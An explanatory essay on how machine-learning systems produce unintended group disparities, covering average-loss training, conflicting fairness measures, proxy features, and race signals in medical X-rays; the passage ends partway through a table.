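# Unpredictable Bias from Machine-Learned Patterns and Unintended Disparities from Unclear Objectives

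## How models learn patterns and how disparities are measured

Machine-learning systems help people decide who gets a job interview, a loan, extra medical care or bail. Developers build such a system by giving a computer many past cases and having it search for statistical patterns that predict an outcome. The resulting decisions can differ between groups in ways nobody intended. The cause is sometimes a pattern the developers did not choose and may be unable to see, and sometimes the goal they set. That goal may be vague, rest on a convenient stand-in for what they care about, or leave open who should benefit.

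A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or error rates, whether or not it is unjust. Bias is a systematic disadvantage to some people that the system's purpose does not justify. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, illustrates the difference with Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016 the journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper found that in many US cities, a Black resident was less than half as likely as a white one to have an address that qualified. Amazon replied that it had chosen neighbourhoods based on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Counting residents is enough to show the disparity, but whether it amounts to bias is open to argument and depends partly on history. The chapter points out that there would have been no similar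 outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

### Training as the minimising of average error

Supervised learning, the usual way of building a predictor, starts from a table of past cases. Each case has features, which are inputs such as a postcode, a pixel or a reaction time. Each case also has a label, which is the recorded value of the target variable, the quantity the model should learn to predict. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it. It turns the features of case i, written x_i, into a prediction f(x_i).

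A loss function then puts a number on how bad each prediction is, given the label y_i. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training is the search for the version of f that makes the average charge over all n cases as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

A neural network is trained in small steps. The computer works out which way to nudge each internal number to lower the average, nudges them all, and repeats. The quantity that training minimises or maximises is called the objective.

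A loss function can give more weight to some mistakes than others. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a lender for whom a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so the lender requires stronger evidence before approving anyone. These weights reflect the lender's costs, and the formula has no term for who bears the errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training cases come from one group and 100 from another. A model that errs on 5 per cent of each group makes 50 mistakes, while one that errs on 3 per cent of the larger group and 15 per cent of the smaller makes 27 + 15 = 42. Training to minimise the number of mistakes would select the second model, even though its error rate is five times as high for the smaller group.

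The same average can be written as a sum over groups, in which each group's own average loss counts in proportion to the group's share of the data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof of what follows from this. Take the model with the lowest possible average loss, and any rival whose losses differ for at least one group. If the rival did no worse for any group, it would have to do better for some group, and then its average would be lower still, which is a contradiction. So every rival is worse for somebody. Minimising the average settles a trade-off between groups, and it does so by head count. (The proof concerns the true minimum within a given family of models. Real training can stop short of that point, so improvements that cost nobody anything may remain.)

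*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in automated test scoring. The data were short science answers by eighth-graders in California, which human raters had marked 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14 per cent of the answers and seldom got the top mark, so their top-scoring answers made up less than 1 per cent of the data. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on deliberately small samples for five test questions, with ten runs for each. The models matched the human marks on roughly 89 to 94 per cent of answers, but the gap between English learners and other students in the rate of top marks was 3.4 to 9.0 per cent larger in the models' marks than in the human ones.

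The widening was only about one percentage point in absolute terms, and the researchers had partly created the scarcity of training data themselves. Still, it was statistically significant on all five questions and did not show up in overall accuracy. On one question, Wang and colleagues added 20 synthetic top-scoring answers, written in the style of English learners, to the training data. The widening then disappeared, and accuracy went from 90.17 to 90.22 per cent.

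### Patterns that nobody wrote down

A programmer who writes rules for screening job applicants has to name the criteria, such as a degree and three years' experience, and anyone can read them and object. *Introduction* says that machine learning instead "lets us defer the question of relevance to the data themselves". The developers supply whatever features they have, and training keeps the combinations that lower the average loss.

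Machine learning is powerful because it can handle tasks whose rules no one can write down. People recognise a cat at a glance but cannot list all the rules they use, so no one could program those rules by hand. A model can learn workable ones from labelled pictures. But its developers may not know what it relies on, because even inspecting every number inside a neural network does not give them a list of reasons for its output.

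Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to hold this against them at sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable. An ordinary loss function doesn't account for culpability. If age helps predict the label, training will tend to produce a model that uses age. Deleting the age column may achieve little when other columns act as proxy features, carrying the same information.

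These problems don't make human judgement a safer baseline. The same chapter cites Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn, who found in 2002 that automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate than manual underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. Learned patterns can narrow disparities as well as widen them, so measurement is needed to find out which has happened.

### Five measures and one example

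Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that the employer later learns who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 30 |
| Selected and qualified | 42 | 14 |
| Selected but not qualified | 8 | 16 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, here 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group B's is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. US guidance has long treated values under 0.8 as a warning sign. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, but its official standing is now in doubt. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal personnel office removed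 the Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July 2026, after the Justice Department found their framework inconsistent with federal employment law. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, also planned to rescind its part, with final action projected for November 2026.

The impact ratio does not account for who was qualified, unlike the false-negative rate, which is the share of qualified people the model rejects. In the table, the model rejects 18 of the 60 qualified people in group A and 6 of the 20 in group B. Both rates are 30 per cent, so the false-negative gap is zero. If another model had the same results for group A and also selected 30 people from group B, but only 10 of the 20 qualified ones, the impact ratio would still be 0.6, while the false-negative gap would be 20 percentage points.

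A score is calibrated if it matches the share of people with that score who turn out to be positive cases. For example, 70 per cent of people who score 0.7 should be positive cases. The score is calibrated by group if this holds within each group. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no decision is the share of selected people who are qualified. In the table, that share is 84 per cent for group A (42 of 50) and 47 per cent for group B (14 of 30).

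AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If "selected" counts as a high score and "rejected" as a low one, with ties counted as half, the AUROC in the table is 0.75 for both groups. The model treats the groups alike by AUROC and the false-negative gap, but not by the impact ratio or the share of selected cases that are positive.

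### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement in the table is no accident of the numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are positive cases, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of positive and negative cases that the model selects. Then the share of selected people who are truly positive is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If two groups have the same true positive rate and false positive rate but different base rates, the fraction of selected cases that are positive must differ between them, unless the model selects no negative cases or no positive ones. *Classification* proves this and gives a parallel proof for scores. So calibration by group and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when base rates differ.

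The result became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. Because the base rates differed, an imperfect tool could not have equalised both the error rates and the likelihood of reoffending at each score across the two groups.

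Ordinary training tends to favour calibration over equal error rates. A model that predicts as well as its features allow is calibrated for any group those features identify, so training often produces approximate calibration, and unequal error rates with it, even when no one aims for either. Evidence that a system is calibrated is therefore weak evidence that its errors fall evenly across groups. Defenders of equal error rates have to explain why a model should perform worse than it could for some groups in order to equalise them. They respond by asking, in the textbook's words, "Who bears the cost of misclassification?"

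Benger and Ligett show in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that when the features reveal group membership, developers can give up some calibration to get closer to equal error rates, along a continuous curve. When the features only partly reveal it, full calibration by group may be impossible. Benger and Ligett measure closeness using averages and acknowledge that small subgroups count for less in them, so the head-count problem recurs in the measure of fairness. Green and Hu, quoted in the Encyclopedia, object that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their objection concerns what people conclude from the statistics, but people still need to know those statistics.

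### What "unpredictable" means

A disparity is unpredictable when people did not know enough beforehand to predict it, even though the model may be deterministic. Developers can be ignorant of several separate things, and they can know one without knowing the others.

Developers may not know which group a model will perform worse for. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) splits the average loss into a majority part and a minority part, but notes that the split is generally unknown and that the same data can contain several kinds of minority. Tests of the face-search tool that British police run on their national database show how a coarse grouping can mislead. At a lower setting of the tool, the false-match rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident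 Database. The figure for Black subjects combined 0.4 per cent for men with 9.9 per cent for women, a difference of about 25-fold that a check by race alone would have missed.

Whether a group gains or loses can be uncertain too. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a single model fitted to a limited sample and used for two groups. Chance errors in the fit always raise the combined loss, but they can lower one group's loss while raising the other's by more. In large samples, the probability that these errors leave a given group worse off is close to 50%.

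The size of a disparity can also be hard to predict, even when its direction is foreseeable. In the test-scoring study, Wang and colleagues had theoretical grounds to expect that English learners would be disadvantaged, but the size of the disadvantage varied with the question and with the random starting point of training. On the question where the gap widened most on average, by 1.56 percentage points, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.26 points.

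Finally, developers may not know where a disparity will appear or which operator configurations will produce it. The police figures come from one configuration and do not establish how the tool behaves in others. They also do not prove that nobody knew of the problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, complained that it had not been told earlier. That is a failure of disclosure, and it leaves open what the police and the Home Office could have foreseen.

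Unpredictable bias from learned patterns resembles an older idea, "emergent bias", which appears only once real users have a finished system. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes emergent bias from bias that a system takes over from society and bias that comes from technical design. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Friedman, Brok and colleagues, traces emergent bias to later changes in knowledge, users or cultural values. For example, educational software that rewards competitive play puts students from a more cooperative culture at a disadvantage. Unpredictable bias from learned patterns needs no such change. The test-scoring models disadvantaged English learners as soon as training ended, even though those students came from the same population that had supplied the training data. The two ideas overlap when a learned pattern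 holds for the original population but fails for a new one. Friedman and colleagues also thought it "almost always possible" to identify the other two types of bias when a system is designed or introduced. That view was reasonable for software whose rules people had written, but it is much harder to hold for rules found by an automated search.

### Two routes to disparity

An unintended disparity can enter the training formula in two places. The first is f, the patterns the model learns. Training may settle on a proxy feature or on a signal that no human can perceive. It may also be able to produce many models that score equally well on the objective but treat people differently, which is called underspecification. The second is the goal, which is defined by the label y and the loss. Someone has to turn an idea such as "a good employee" into a recorded quantity, and someone decides, often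 by omission, whether it matters who receives the benefits.

The two routes to disparity need different checks. Comparing error rates between groups can expose a harmful pattern, if someone thinks to compare the right groups, but not a badly chosen label. Errors are measured against the label, so a model that reproduced a bad label perfectly would show no errors for any group.

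## How a model reconstructs a characteristic it was never given

A developer who wants a model to ignore race or sex can delete those columns before training. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and most consider it inadequate. The standard reason, given in the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), is that proxy features such as a person's location remain in the data. These features can bring group membership back into the model's decisions.

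### One proxy feature

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of past borrowers from two groups, and 90 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B repaid their loans. The lender deletes the column that records the group but keeps the one that records a trait shared by 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Within each group, borrowers with the trait repaid at the same rate as those without it.

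The trait still predicts repayment in the pooled data. Of every 100 people who have it, 80 come from A and 20 from B, so 72 + 14 = 86 repay. Of every 100 people without it, 20 come from A and 80 from B, so 18 + 56 = 74 repay. A model trained to estimate the chance of repayment will use the trait, because doing so lowers its average training loss. If the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 80 per cent, everyone with the trait gets a loan and nobody else does. The lender would therefore approve 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, an impact ratio of 0.25.

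Every label in this example is accurate, yet a 20-point difference in repayment has become a 60-point difference in approval. A member of B who would have repaid has an 80 per cent chance of rejection, compared with 20 per cent for a member of A who would have repaid.

Keeping the group column would have been worse for group B. The model would have scored everyone in A at 90 per cent and everyone in B at 70 per cent, so the same cutoff would have approved all of A and none of B. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) explains why calibrated scores can widen the gap between groups. Calibration makes a group's average score match its base rate, but the group's selection rate depends on how many of its scores clear the cutoff.

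Deleting the protected characteristic can help, even though it doesn't solve the problem. On several datasets, Höltgen and Oliver found that models without the characteristic had smaller gaps in selection rates and almost the same accuracy. They also re-examined an Austrian system for allocating job training to unemployed people, which used gender as an input. Officials had defended it by saying that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. A model without gender would have performed equally well with a smaller disparity.

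### Many weak signals

A lender could notice and remove a trait as lopsided as the one above, but it is much harder to deal with many features that each reveal almost nothing.

A yes/no signal that is present in 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another is barely better than guessing at telling the groups apart. If we pick a random person from each group, the probability that the first has the signal and the second lacks it is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and the probability that the two match is 0.495. Counting matches as half gives an AUROC of 0.55.

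If a hundred such signals are independent of one another within each group, the number each person has averages 55 in the first group and 45 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each. For two people picked at random, one from each group, the difference between their counts averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 7. Ranking the pair by count is correct about 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.92. With only ten signals, it would be about 0.67.

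No single feature accounts for the reconstruction. If the groups are the same size, each of the hundred signals has a correlation of only 0.1 with group membership, and deleting any one of them lowers the AUROC by about 0.001. The model can reconstruct group membership without anyone building a group classifier on purpose. If group membership predicts the label, each signal also predicts the label very slightly, so training gives each one a small weight, and these weights add up.

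*Classification* gives a real example of one such signal, visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history can reveal much more than a single visit. With enough features of this kind, a model retrained without the protected characteristic can compute essentially the same function as before.

Real signals overlap, so each one adds less new information than an independent signal would. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well the remaining features predict a characteristic in datasets that fairness researchers often use.

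| Data | Characteristic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| Census income records | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Crime rates in US communities | Ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Census income records | Sex | 0.93 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Light or dark skin | 0.89 |
| German credit records | Over 25 or not | 0.79 |
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 0.69 |
| Census employment records | Race | 0.68 |

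Images are an extreme case, and models can also predict race from X-rays. At the other end of the table, the 15 features in the employment records together predict race only moderately well. How well a model can reconstruct a characteristic depends on the data, and developers can measure this.

The researchers also deleted the strongest predictors of sex from the census income records one at a time. The AUROC for predicting sex started at 0.93 with 13 features, was still 0.78 after six deletions, and fell to 0.57 after the seventh. A developer who had stopped at three or four would have lost useful data while leaving sex largely predictable from the remaining features.

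### Screening features one at a time

Lenders screen for proxies, mostly one feature at a time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research in which practitioners described looking for high correlations and keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Regulators have given lenders no firm thresholds.

Correlation is an average over everyone, so it can miss a few people whom a feature identifies exactly. If a feature is "yes" for a few members of a group and "no" for everybody else, its correlation with the group is weak, even though everyone with a "yes" is a member. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a test that finds the value or range of a feature where the group's share is highest and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold.

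The threshold for identifying a proxy has to vary with the size of the group. Suppose a lender flagged a value as a proxy whenever 95 per cent of the people with it belonged to the group. If the group made up half of all applicants, the value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members, but if it made up 3 per cent, the value would have to be about 614 times as common. The lender would therefore hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority. Sharma instead fixes the ratio between how common the value is among members and non-members, and uses it to calculate a separate threshold for each group.

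A lender doesn't have to delete a flagged feature. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, so a lender could trim the values until they no longer identify older people. Sharma's method automates this kind of adjustment. On synthetic and public data, the adjusted features revealed less about which group a person belonged to and gave better predictions than deleting the features did.

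But the test checks only one feature at a time. Each of the hundred signals above is only 1.2 times as common in one group as in the other, so each would pass at any sensible threshold. Yet the odds that someone with 60 of them belongs to the first group are about 55 to 1.

### Proxy discrimination

In US law, a neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) classifies such a practice as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of that disparate impact. The loan example meets this definition, since the trait is useful to the lender only because it separates A from B.

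One example is a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, gene variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the insurer added genetic test results to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers end up paying more, because membership would predict claims just as well after the insurer controlled for race.

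The insurer may not know any of this, because it only asked for a model that predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz argue that such unintentional proxy discrimination is almost inevitable when the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Banning the obvious proxies leads the model to rely on less obvious ones. "Inevitable" is too strong for a dataset like the employment records above, where the available features reveal little about race, but the argument becomes stronger as firms buy more data.

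More data can also remove the problem, depending on why the trait predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, and nothing else predicts it as well, so extra data can only supply better proxies for the gene, such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, so sex adds less to a model's predictions once insurers have sensor data on sudden braking. If an employer needs tall workers, a model without height data may use shopping habits as a proxy for sex and sex as a proxy for height, but recording height makes both unnecessary. Prince and Schwarcz concede that real cases mix these causes, which makes it extremely difficult to say in advance how likely a model is to discriminate by proxy.

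Cofone (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that it is hard and sometimes impossible to predict which proxies a system will find, or whether it will find one at all. When Amazon discovered that a hiring tool discriminated by gender, it changed the tool to ignore words that denoted gender, but the output still tracked gender through other words in the résumés. Proxies can also appear later, when information that was unrelated to race comes to correlate with it. Blocking every proxy would remove legitimate information, because many proxies carry both. Education, for example, may correlate with race, but it also predicts job performance. A system that ignored everything correlated with a protected characteristic would have to decide almost at random.

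Cofone adds that using a proxy changes who is harmed. Cofone calls the trait in the loan example a transfer proxy. A lender that uses it instead of group membership spares the 20 per cent of B who have the trait and harms the 20 per cent of A who lack it. Other proxies only reduce the number of people harmed. If applicants give initials in place of first names, an employer who is prejudiced against Latinos can still discriminate by surname, but can't identify people who have only a Spanish-sounding first name. Cofone therefore thinks some proxies are tolerable and recommends altering the training data rather than trying to block every proxy.

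### Hiding the characteristic only at decision time

Some methods use the protected characteristic during training, to push selection rates closer together, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. They are intended to provide both equal outcomes and equal treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that withholding the characteristic can have a drawback, because a model that does not receive group membership as an input can favour the disadvantaged group only by favouring people whose other features resemble the group's.

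In a simulated hiring dataset, men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and employers had hired on experience alone. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but greater on average for women. An ordinary model selected women at 26 per cent of the rate for men. A model trained for parity raised that figure to 105 per cent, partly by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some inexperienced men with long hair gained places. Accuracy fell from 96 to 74 per cent.

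The second test used about 9,000 real applications to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances in the data to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUROC 0.59). The parity method, which was meant to help women, switched 43 applicants from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of men, though five is a small number and the bias was artificial.

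Lipton and colleagues prove that, for a given pair of selection rates, using the characteristic openly is at least as accurate as the hidden approach. The decision-maker sets a separate cutoff for each group, so the ranking within each group stays intact and nobody gains or loses a place because of hair length. In the admissions test, separate cutoffs made women's selection rate about equal to men's and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the parity method. The law may forbid such cutoffs, which is why developers turned to the hidden approach.

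Guessing the characteristic does not solve this problem either. US lenders seldom have records of race, and usually estimate it from names and addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal treatment of the guessed groups does not guarantee equal treatment of the real ones. For example, suppose applicants fall into four equal-sized profiles that are 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent women. A lender guesses that everyone in the first two is a woman and everyone in the last two is a man. If it approves only the first and third profiles, it approves half of each guessed group, but 65 per cent of the actual women and 35 per cent of the actual men.

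### Proxies and biased labels

People often blame disparities on training data that contain too few members of a group. Ceccon and colleagues tested that explanation against two others, biased labels and strong proxies, on the eight tasks in the table above. They altered the training data and left the test data unchanged.

First they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Even when they removed all of them, the false-negative gap grew significantly in only two of the eight tasks. It rose from 8 to 21 percentage points for sex in the income records and from 1 to 6 points for sex in the X-rays. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that scarce data had a small effect in test scoring.

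Then they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, to imitate a biased record-keeper. In the income records, changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap to 21 points, the same as removing every woman. Changing all of them widened it to 55 points. In the X-ray data, the gap grew from 1 to 48 points.

In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, the employment records and COMPAS, the gap between groups did not change significantly even when every favourable label was wrong. If other features clearly identify a group's members, a model can learn to lower only that group's scores. Otherwise, the false labels lower scores in both groups. Deleting the strongest proxies reduced the effect of false labels on the gap, which supports this explanation.

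Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised under-representation. They also suggest that when labels are biased, a group may do better if developers leave it out of the training data. When they changed a fifth of the labels, excluding the group produced a smaller gap in six of the eight tasks, but most of these differences were within the variation between runs. The main result is better supported, although the researchers changed the labels at random and had to treat the original labels as correct.

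### When a model corrects biased inputs

In a blog post using simulated students, Stucchio (2016) made the counterargument that a model with sufficiently informative inputs will correct a bias in them. Two test scores predicted college performance, and each understated Black students' ability by half a point. College performance was recorded fairly. Stucchio fitted a linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Each test received a weight of about a third, so together the biased scores lowered a Black student's prediction by about a third of a point. The regression also added 0.32 points to Black students' predictions, which almost exactly cancelled the bias.

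When Stucchio deleted race, the correction disappeared and the model underestimated Black students by about 0.3 points. Three features that weakly indicated race restored part of the correction, so here proxies reduced the harm that removing race had done to the disadvantaged group. When the tests were unbiased, the model gave those same features weights close to zero. A model with features that indicate race may therefore not use them to reconstruct it if race adds nothing to the prediction.

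The argument is sound under certain conditions, the most demanding of which is that the outcome is recorded fairly. If professors had also marked Black students down by a third of a point, the regression would not have included a bonus for them, and its predictions would have reproduced the professors' bias. Stucchio cites an analysis of real students in which admission tests overpredicted the college performance of Black students and underpredicted that of women and Asian students. This is evidence about the tests only if college grades are a fair measure.

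The model also needs data on group membership, or good proxies for it, and enough cases from each group. A company whose past employees are all white has no data from which to estimate a correction for anyone else. Stucchio replies that the resulting error could just as easily favour the excluded group, and that an organisation can admit enough people from that group to find out.

Correcting a bias is also different from removing a disparity. In another of Stucchio's simulations, Black students actually performed worse at college because of earlier disadvantages, and the regression predicted that they would. Similarly, the inputs in the loan example contain no measurement error to correct, but the lender still rejects four-fifths of group B.

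Finally, a bonus for a whole group cannot supply information that the inputs lack. Cofone describes two equally skilled groups, one of which has less informative credentials. An accurate model will keep its estimates for that group closer to the average. This helps the group's weakest candidates, but its strongest get lower estimates than equally strong candidates from the other group.

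## Group signals in medical images that clinicians cannot see

X-rays can contain pixel patterns that reveal a patient's race or age but that no specialist may be able to point to, whereas a lender can at least read the names of proxy features. Medical imaging is the best-studied case of such hidden patterns. Researchers have looked for group information in the images, tested whether diagnostic models use it, and tried to predict which patients will suffer more errors.

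### Recognising race in an X-ray

Radiologists have generally assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and stayed above 0.9 on those from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other hospitals and 0.81 on mammograms.

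People do much worse than AI models at identifying a patient's demographic group from medical images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to label 480 chest X-rays by sex, age and race. The radiologists were fairly good at recognising sex, much worse at age, and only marginally better than chance at race.

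Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race without the images.

| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images themselves. The models still recognised race when the researchers used only X-rays with no recorded disease (0.94) and when they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density (0.94 to 0.96).

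The researchers then degraded the images. One filter removed fine detail and left blurred shapes, while another removed the shapes and left edges and texture. Models trained on heavily filtered images of either kind could still recognise race, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Reducing the resolution to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than guessing. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole, so deleting any one part does little to hide race, just as deleting one of the hundred weak signals in a loan application does.

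Two results are less clear-cut. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a model on data with an equalised distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the table suggests, or the model may have had fewer images to learn from. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier team reused models trained on other data.

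The study covers only Asian, Black and white patients and treats race as a social category. The signal could therefore come from people's living conditions as well as their anatomy.

### How hospitals take the images

Part of the signal comes from the way hospitals take X-rays, as Lotter reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, identify patient position as a major contributor. When a patient can stand, technicians usually take the X-ray from back to front, but for a bedridden patient they often use a portable machine and take it from front to back. If members of one group more often arrive too ill to stand, the view alone gives a clue to group membership.

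Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that differences in imaging practice explained the models' ability to recognise race, because models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still do it. But staff at one hospital, using one machine, can position patients differently.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues discarded the structure of each image and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts were enough to identify race, even though Gichoya and colleagues had found average brightness useless.

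Acquisition settings explain part of the group signal, which is encouraging because a hospital can record them and correct for them. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any image feature that accounted for the rest.

### Error gaps in diagnostic models

Hospitals use models to detect disease rather than to recognise race, but these models can make more errors for some groups than for others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on about 707,000 chest X-rays from three public collections to recognise those free of disease. They then measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labels healthy.

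In the collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The models were also less likely to label healthy members of these groups as ill, so their errors for these patients were skewed towards "healthy" rather than more frequent in both directions.

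The pattern was different for the share of "healthy" results that were wrong, which was lower for women than for men and lower for young patients than for old ones. Young patients are less often ill, so a "healthy" result is more often right for them. The labels used to measure the models' errors were extracted by software from doctors' reports, so they already included any underdiagnosis by the doctors.

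Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* whether such gaps are related to group information inside the model. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four characteristics (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. For each model, they measured encoding, which is the presence of information about a characteristic in the model's internal representation. To do this, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict the characteristic from the numbers the model computes just before its diagnosis.

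Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models identified disease-free X-rays, 0.71 for race when they detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when they detected a collapsed lung. Gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of shortcuts, patterns that predict the target in the training data but have no sound connection to it. The correlation supports that interpretation but does not prove it, because a setting that makes a model encode more about age could also widen its error gap for some other reason. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues test for shortcuts more directly by varying how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and checking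 whether fairness changes with it.

The 2025 study compared CheXzero with radiologists on gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race. CheXzero is a vision-language model that learned from pairs of X-rays and written reports, with no disease labels. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, at detecting three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its gaps were larger than theirs. On a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between young and old patients exceeded 20 points for 45.

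The comparison with radiologists is less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are too small for a sample of 666 images and probably come from running the test on 1,000 resampled copies of the data. If the sample resembled the rest of the Stanford collection, it contained only about 36 X-rays of Black patients. The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' results, which can hide individual biases in opposite directions.

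### Information that a model may not use

A model's diagnosis depends on how much weight its last step gives to each of its internal numbers. The combination of numbers that reveals race may have a weight close to zero, so finding that a model encodes race does not prove that it uses race to make the diagnosis. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, adds that a gap in performance between groups does not prove this either.

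Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether six foundation models use information about patient characteristics to detect findings on X-rays. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's internal representations that predicted a given characteristic, retrained the last step, and measured how much worse it had become at detecting ten findings on Boston X-rays.

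| Characteristic | Encoding (AUROC) | AUROC lost after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

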